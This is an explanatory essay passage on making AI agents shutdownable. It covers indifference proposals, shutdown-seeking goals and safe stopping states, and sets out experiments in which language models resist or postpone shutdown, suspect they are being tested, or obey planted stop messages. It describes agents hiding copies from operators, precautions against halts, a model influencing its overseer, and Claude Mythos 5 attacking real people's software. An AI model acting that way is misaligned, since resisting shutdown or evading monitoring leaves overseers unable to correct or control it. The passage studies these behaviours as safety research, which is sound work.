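Defining when a run ends is easy for one program on one computer, but harder for an agent that can copy itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes a copy to help with its work and can hide the copy from its operators by giving up 0.1 paperclips. Operators stop a visible copy together with the original, but a hidden copy goes on to make 5 more paperclips, which the agent values even though they are made after the original stops. If the run's length counts only the original's steps, hiding the copy gains 4.9 paperclips at every length, so a neutral agent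 hides it. If the run lasts until the last copy stops, hiding the copy loses 0.1 paperclips and otherwise only makes long runs more likely, so a neutral agent leaves it visible.

Thornley points out that perfect copies of a neutral agent are also neutral, and that making capable successors that aren't neutral would probably require a training process that people could watch for. According to one reply in the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a later account of the proposal, the preference structure alone doesn't guarantee anything about subagents, but neutral agents won't sacrifice anything to create them secretly. In the example, the claim about secret creation is true under the second rule for measuring length but not under the first.

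Designers also need a rule for how pauses count toward length. If they measure length in hours until somebody deletes the agent, a weekend's pause means the agent makes fewer paperclips in the same length, so it has a reason to prevent the pause. If they count only the steps the agent takes, it loses nothing by pausing.

Trainers must apply the same rule to calculate rewards. They put the agent through the same environment many times, prevent it from remembering its earlier choices, and pay it less for lengths it has chosen often. In the i-th run, a coin worth c earns

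λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected at that length. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, repeating the first run's length in the second run multiplies the reward by 0.95, while switching multiplies it by 1.05. Because the agent can't remember which length it chose before, it does best by choosing at random. The trainer must know the length of every run to calculate a and m.

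Representing the shutdown event is trivial in a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from square to square. The first tests, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, used simple agents on a single board. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 boards with coins and a button that delays shutdown. Each agent received the number of steps left until shutdown as an input, so it did not have to infer when its run would end.

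The agents were tested on 200 new boards and scored on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is. With two lengths, it is 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one and 1 for an agent that chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available at the chosen length.

| Training algorithm and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
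|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, length-based reward | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, length-based reward | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of such boards. In another test, the model could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer, which reduced oversight. It did so in 47% of cases, compared with 91% after training with an ordinary reward.

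The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested whether two larger models would accept a lower score at every run length to make a longer run more likely. Training reduced the average probability of this choice from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. These tests offered gambles, while the training prompts had offered only guaranteed outcomes, so the effect carried over to a new kind of choice. But Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so gave a better score at every length. It may have learned to avoid tampering with shutdown in general, a different rule from the one Thornley describes. The tests also presented changes in shutdown time as part of the options, whereas a deployed agent would have to work out whether, say, starting a copy on another server prolongs its run.

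### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an agent the goal of shutting itself down. In Cullen and colleagues' summary, the agent does useful work as a means to that end. For instance, operators might agree to switch it off once it has finished a job. Designers must define shutdown under this approach because it is the agent's goal.

An agent whose goal is to be shut down looks for the easiest state that satisfies its definition of shutdown. If the definition is that a status register reads "off", the agent can write "off" into the register and keep running. If the definition is too narrow and counts only deletion, the agent has a reason to prevent a pause that would delay its deletion, even though the operators may want that pause.

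The definition also has to specify how long shutdown lasts. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a shutdown state as one that the agent can't escape. The "death" state in earlier work by Martin and colleagues is also inescapable, and their agent goes there immediately if it can. Real computers fit this description poorly because people can usually switch them back on.

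Suppose shutdown is worth 1 to the agent only if it is permanent, and operators restart the agent 30% of the time. An ordinary shutdown is then worth 0.7, and the agent will give up as much as 0.3 to wreck its hardware or otherwise prevent a restart. If being off for one second is enough to earn the full value, this incentive disappears. But the agent could then satisfy its goal by switching itself off and arranging to restart a second later.

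### What state should the agent stop in?

Stopping can itself be unsafe. Suppose the building-construction agent described by Soares and colleagues is holding a steel beam with its crane when the order to stop arrives. The delays and risks below are invented.

| What the agent does before it stops | Delay | Chance of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Lets go of the beam | None | 20% |
| Lowers the beam | 10 minutes | 1% |
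| Lowers the beam and props up the walls | 2 days | 0.5% |
| Finishes the building | 6 months | 0.1% |

If the shutdown utility function counts only injuries, the agent keeps working until the building is finished. If a day's delay counts as much as a 1% chance of injury, the agent lowers the beam and stops. That is probably what its operators want, unless they pressed the button because the crane was swinging towards a crowd. In that case, the ten minutes needed to lower the beam is too long, and the agent should do something else, such as freeze with the beam in the air. A fixed penalty for delay does not depend on why people want the agent to stop.

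With safe interruptibility, designers must handle this in the interruption policy, which has to act acceptably in every state where an interruption can start. Holtman's stop-button agent would need a prepared shutdown policy for the crane.

For Thornley's agents, one question is whether the trajectory ends when the order arrives or when the beam reaches the ground. If it ends when the order arrives, the agent lowers the beam afterwards, so its training has to cover what it does then. An agent that seeks shutdown would let go of the beam if that were the quickest way to satisfy its definition of shutdown.

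### Halts that the model need not recognise

Operators can also stop a model by halting the computers that run it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a model's output when somebody orders a halt. This works even if the model can't recognise a request to stop and has no concept of shutdown. But the operators need to know where the model and any copies of it are running, and which programs it has started that will continue without it. They also have to make sure that a sudden halt doesn't leave a task in a dangerous state, such as a beam hanging from a crane.

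Even a halt that works perfectly may affect what the model does beforehand. A model that has read about the halting system could copy its work elsewhere before anyone orders a halt. Training can have a similar effect even on a model that has read nothing about halts, particularly with policy-gradient methods. Suppose a completed task gives a reward of 1, a halted run gives 0, and operators halt 10% of training runs. The average reward is 0.9. If the model by chance tries a precaution that prevents halts but lowers the reward by 0.05, its average rises to 0.95, so training reinforces the precaution.

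Trainers could discard the halted runs, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is also likely to introduce a bias. Suppose a careful method always earns a reward of 0.8. A risky method earns 1 in half its runs and goes wrong in the other half, and operators halt every run that goes wrong. The risky method averages 0.5 if halted runs count as zero, but 1 if they are discarded, so discarding them makes training favour the risky method.

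## How do language models recognise a shutdown request?

A language model receives a description of the shutdown event in words, not a formal definition such as the set Press or Holtman's function stop_pressed(s). It has to infer from its context (the text it is working from) whether those words are an order to stop, who gave the order and what stopping involves. Experiments on current language models show whether they recognise the event at all. They don't test the indifference theorems, because developers do not build these models with utility indifference, and the models have no explicit utility function to which a compensation term could be added.

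### A maths task with an interruption

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research reported in 2025 that several language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown that would have interrupted their task. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published the same year by Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind, tested whether such models are trying to survive or are unsure what their instructions require.

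Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems. A user message told it to keep running a command that fetched the next problem until it received the message "Done", and then to submit all its answers. When the model fetched the third problem, it also received a notice that running the command again would shut the model down. To comply, it had to run the command immediately and lose its chance to submit any answers. The researchers counted any other action as non-compliance, even if the model only looked briefly at the files before running the command.

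They ran 1,000 episodes of each version.

| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| The user message doesn't mention shutdown | 7% |
| It says that a shutdown notice may appear and that the model must comply | 84% |
| It says that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and that the model should keep fetching problems | 100% |
| As above, but the model also learns that a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
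| Original user message, but the shutdown instruction comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

In the first version, Gemini most often tried to submit early, save its results or read the scripts. In the second, whenever it failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete the task or at least keep its progress.

The third version specified which instruction took priority and also told Gemini to keep fetching problems. The second change was added because Gemini had sometimes produced no command at all, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. In those episodes, it had recognised the order but carried it out incorrectly. The experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes.

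OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes with the clarified wordings. Zero failures in 1,000 episodes is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and zero in 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6%. Google DeepMind's researchers do not claim that their wording would work in other environments.

In the model of Soares and colleagues, separate components identify the shutdown event, balance it against the task and determine what the agent does afterwards. For language models, a few sentences in a prompt have to do all three.

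### Ambiguity or a reason to resist?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the original environment gives little evidence of a survival drive, because small changes in wording affect the results so much. They don't rule out that the model has a mild preference for staying on. They see the behaviour as a warning about accidents in which neither the user nor the model intends harm.

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but doubts that this shows future models would resist when their actions were leading to a catastrophe. The models in Schlatter and colleagues' experiments faced one kind of task, with no significant harm at stake. Most of the remaining resistance under clearer instructions came from one model out of thirteen, and Google DeepMind's wording eliminated resistance in the three models it tested.

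According to Thorstad, a user instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task lowered the rate only to 67%. It fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

The position of the instruction also matters. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that models in these experiments resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, even though this set of standing instructions ranks above a user's messages. The paper concludes that models treat an instruction as only one more consideration to weigh, however firmly it is phrased.

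One of the researchers behind the original experiments replied that both teams attribute the behaviour largely to a drive to complete tasks. The teams still disagree about how much to conclude from a successful rewording. With so many possible prompts, someone can nearly always find one that removes a particular behaviour, and the wording that worked for Google DeepMind's three models did not eliminate resistance in every model the other team tested.

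Not everyone accepts that the instructions were ambiguous. In the discussion of the study, one commenter argued that someone taking a maths quiz would be unlikely to hide their pen after being told to let anyone who comes for it have it. One of the study's authors instead compared the model's situation to an escape room, where a player who is told that taking the key will end the game may well assume that the real puzzle is to get the key anyway.

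Another commenter thought that the models recognised that shutdown would obstruct their goal, but gave explicit instructions more weight. If so, clearer wording only outweighs the reason to resist, and models may resist again when they give a task more weight. The version in which shutdown came after the answers fits either account, because it removed both the ambiguity and the reason to resist.

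### Six ways of asking an agent to stop

*ShutdownMod* is a newer evaluation that uses many more situations. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recorded programming sessions at chosen points and inserted a message asking the agent to stop. The agent could check the message's digital signature to confirm that it came from a trusted operator. Seven models each faced six messages at ten points in each of 150 sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests.

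On average, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one programming benchmark, 3.6% on a second and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers, but some results were poor. In the developers' conversations, the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 18.2% of direct requests to stop.

Some agents failed because they misinterpreted the message. One message announced that the agent had used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text to read and write) and ordered it to stop at once. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, treated this as a reason to rush its fix through before the budget ran out. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in the developers' conversations, the agent agreed to stop but selected the action for postponing a shutdown. In these cases, as when Gemini produced no command, the agent recognised the request but gave the wrong response.

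The message that produced the fewest failures on all three sets of tasks said that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes, but it did not order the agent to stop. An agent that wants to finish its work has little reason to continue after reading this message, so the result supports the view that the task is what competes with an order to stop.

Models sometimes recognised a shutdown order as genuine and still did not comply. In the developers' conversations, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the signature check had confirmed the order. In another test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. Biyani and colleagues used a second model to label the reasons agents gave, and warn that these labels do not establish an agent's real motivation.

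### Does the model believe the request is real?

A model may understand an order to stop and still think the order is part of a test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda looked for this suspicion in Gemini's reasoning. Among the episodes where Gemini did not comply, it wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge in 33% of those where it had received no warning and 89% of those where the user had told it to comply.

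The second figure is higher because the instruction removed most of the other failures. Per 1,000 episodes, the numbers work out roughly as follows.

| | No warning | Told in advance to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant, wondered about the challenge | 307 | 142 |
| Non-compliant, did not wonder | 623 | 18 |
| Compliant | 70 | 840 |

Telling Gemini to comply nearly eliminated the failures in which it showed no sign of suspecting that the order was part of a puzzle, but only halved the failures in which it did. The study doesn't report how often Gemini suspected this and complied anyway, so the suspicion may not have caused those failures. If it did, a real order that the model mistakes for part of a puzzle has the same effect as an omitted shutdown.

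Newer models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before release, and its article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a decline in several properties that help monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of these properties were weakening faster than they had expected.

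A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that does believe it can still behave as if the situation were real. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes the aim that Claude should behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

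Anthropic's audit suggests that Claude doesn't always manage this. Reviewers who could see the models' internal states judged that awareness of being tested had affected a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much these choices changed or in which direction.

A model that treats a shutdown order as a puzzle may resist it in a test but obey a real operator, so its score makes it look less safe than it is. Another model may comply only because it suspects that the test measures obedience, which makes it look safer than it is. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were much less likely to recognise a test as an evaluation when it came from real developers' conversations, so building shutdown tests from such conversations should reduce both errors.

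A model's suspicion that a situation is simulated can also be a poor excuse for bad behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people unconnected to its evaluation. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that these people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. By the same standard, a model's belief that a shutdown notice was part of a test would not excuse its failure to stop.

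### Who may give the order?

An agent that obeyed every message telling it to stop would be easy to sabotage. Anyone who could put text into a file the agent would read could halt its work. Developers call this kind of attack prompt injection and train models to resist it.

Biyani and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake on their second benchmark. They ran the genuine requests with and without the signature check. They also planted 32 false requests per model in data that the agent read during its task, and offered no check for these.

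| Model | Fails to comply, with check | Fails to comply, without check | Stops for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

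Without a check, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeys nearly all genuine requests and most false ones, while Fable 5 ignores nearly all false requests and almost a quarter of genuine ones. If both mistakes are equally bad, Gemini does better when more than about 80% of requests are genuine. If ignoring a genuine request is ten times as bad as obeying a false one, that threshold falls to about 29%. These thresholds are rough because the false requests all used one wording and the genuine ones used six.

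Fable 5 obeyed every genuine request on this benchmark when the signature check was available. A signature can replace much of the guesswork about who sent a message, but Qwen seldom used the check, even for requests it flagged as suspicious.

Developers also publish rules about whose instructions count. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from operators (the businesses that build products with it) and from users. Claude should not undermine their ability to correct, retrain or shut down their AI systems. It may object, but not by deceiving them, sabotaging their work or resisting shutdown. If these parties disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. If Claude has strong evidence that somebody has stolen it, it should stop helping and become passive, but it still should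 not resist being shut down.

Claude can follow the rule against resisting shutdown without knowing who is switching it off, but when a written order requires it to stop itself, it needs to know who sent the order. Under the constitution, Claude should treat instructions in documents and search results as information, not commands, and should doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It can be less wary of an unverified message that asks it to be more cautious than usual. An order to stop might count as such a message, but so might an order forged by a saboteur, so Claude has to judge whether the order is genuine.

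The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's rules first, then developers' and then users'. Text from tools and quoted documents has no authority unless someone with authority grants it. A model must not make avoiding shutdown a goal of its own. When it works autonomously, it must have an agreed scope with a time limit, and must stop at that limit unless somebody approves an extension. The model needs only a clock to apply this last rule, but the rule doesn't help operators stop the model early.

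The rule about tools suggests another reading of the maths experiment, although neither document governs Gemini. The shutdown notice arrived in the output of a command. By OpenAI's standard, it was information about what would happen next and became an order only in the versions where the user had told the model to comply. Part of the rise from 7% to 84% may therefore reflect a change in the notice's authority.

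The same rule could cause trouble in a real emergency. Suppose a safety monitor detects a fault and writes "stop all work" into a log that the agent reads. The agent should stop if the developers have named the monitor as a source of orders, but if they forgot to, it can keep working without breaking its rules.
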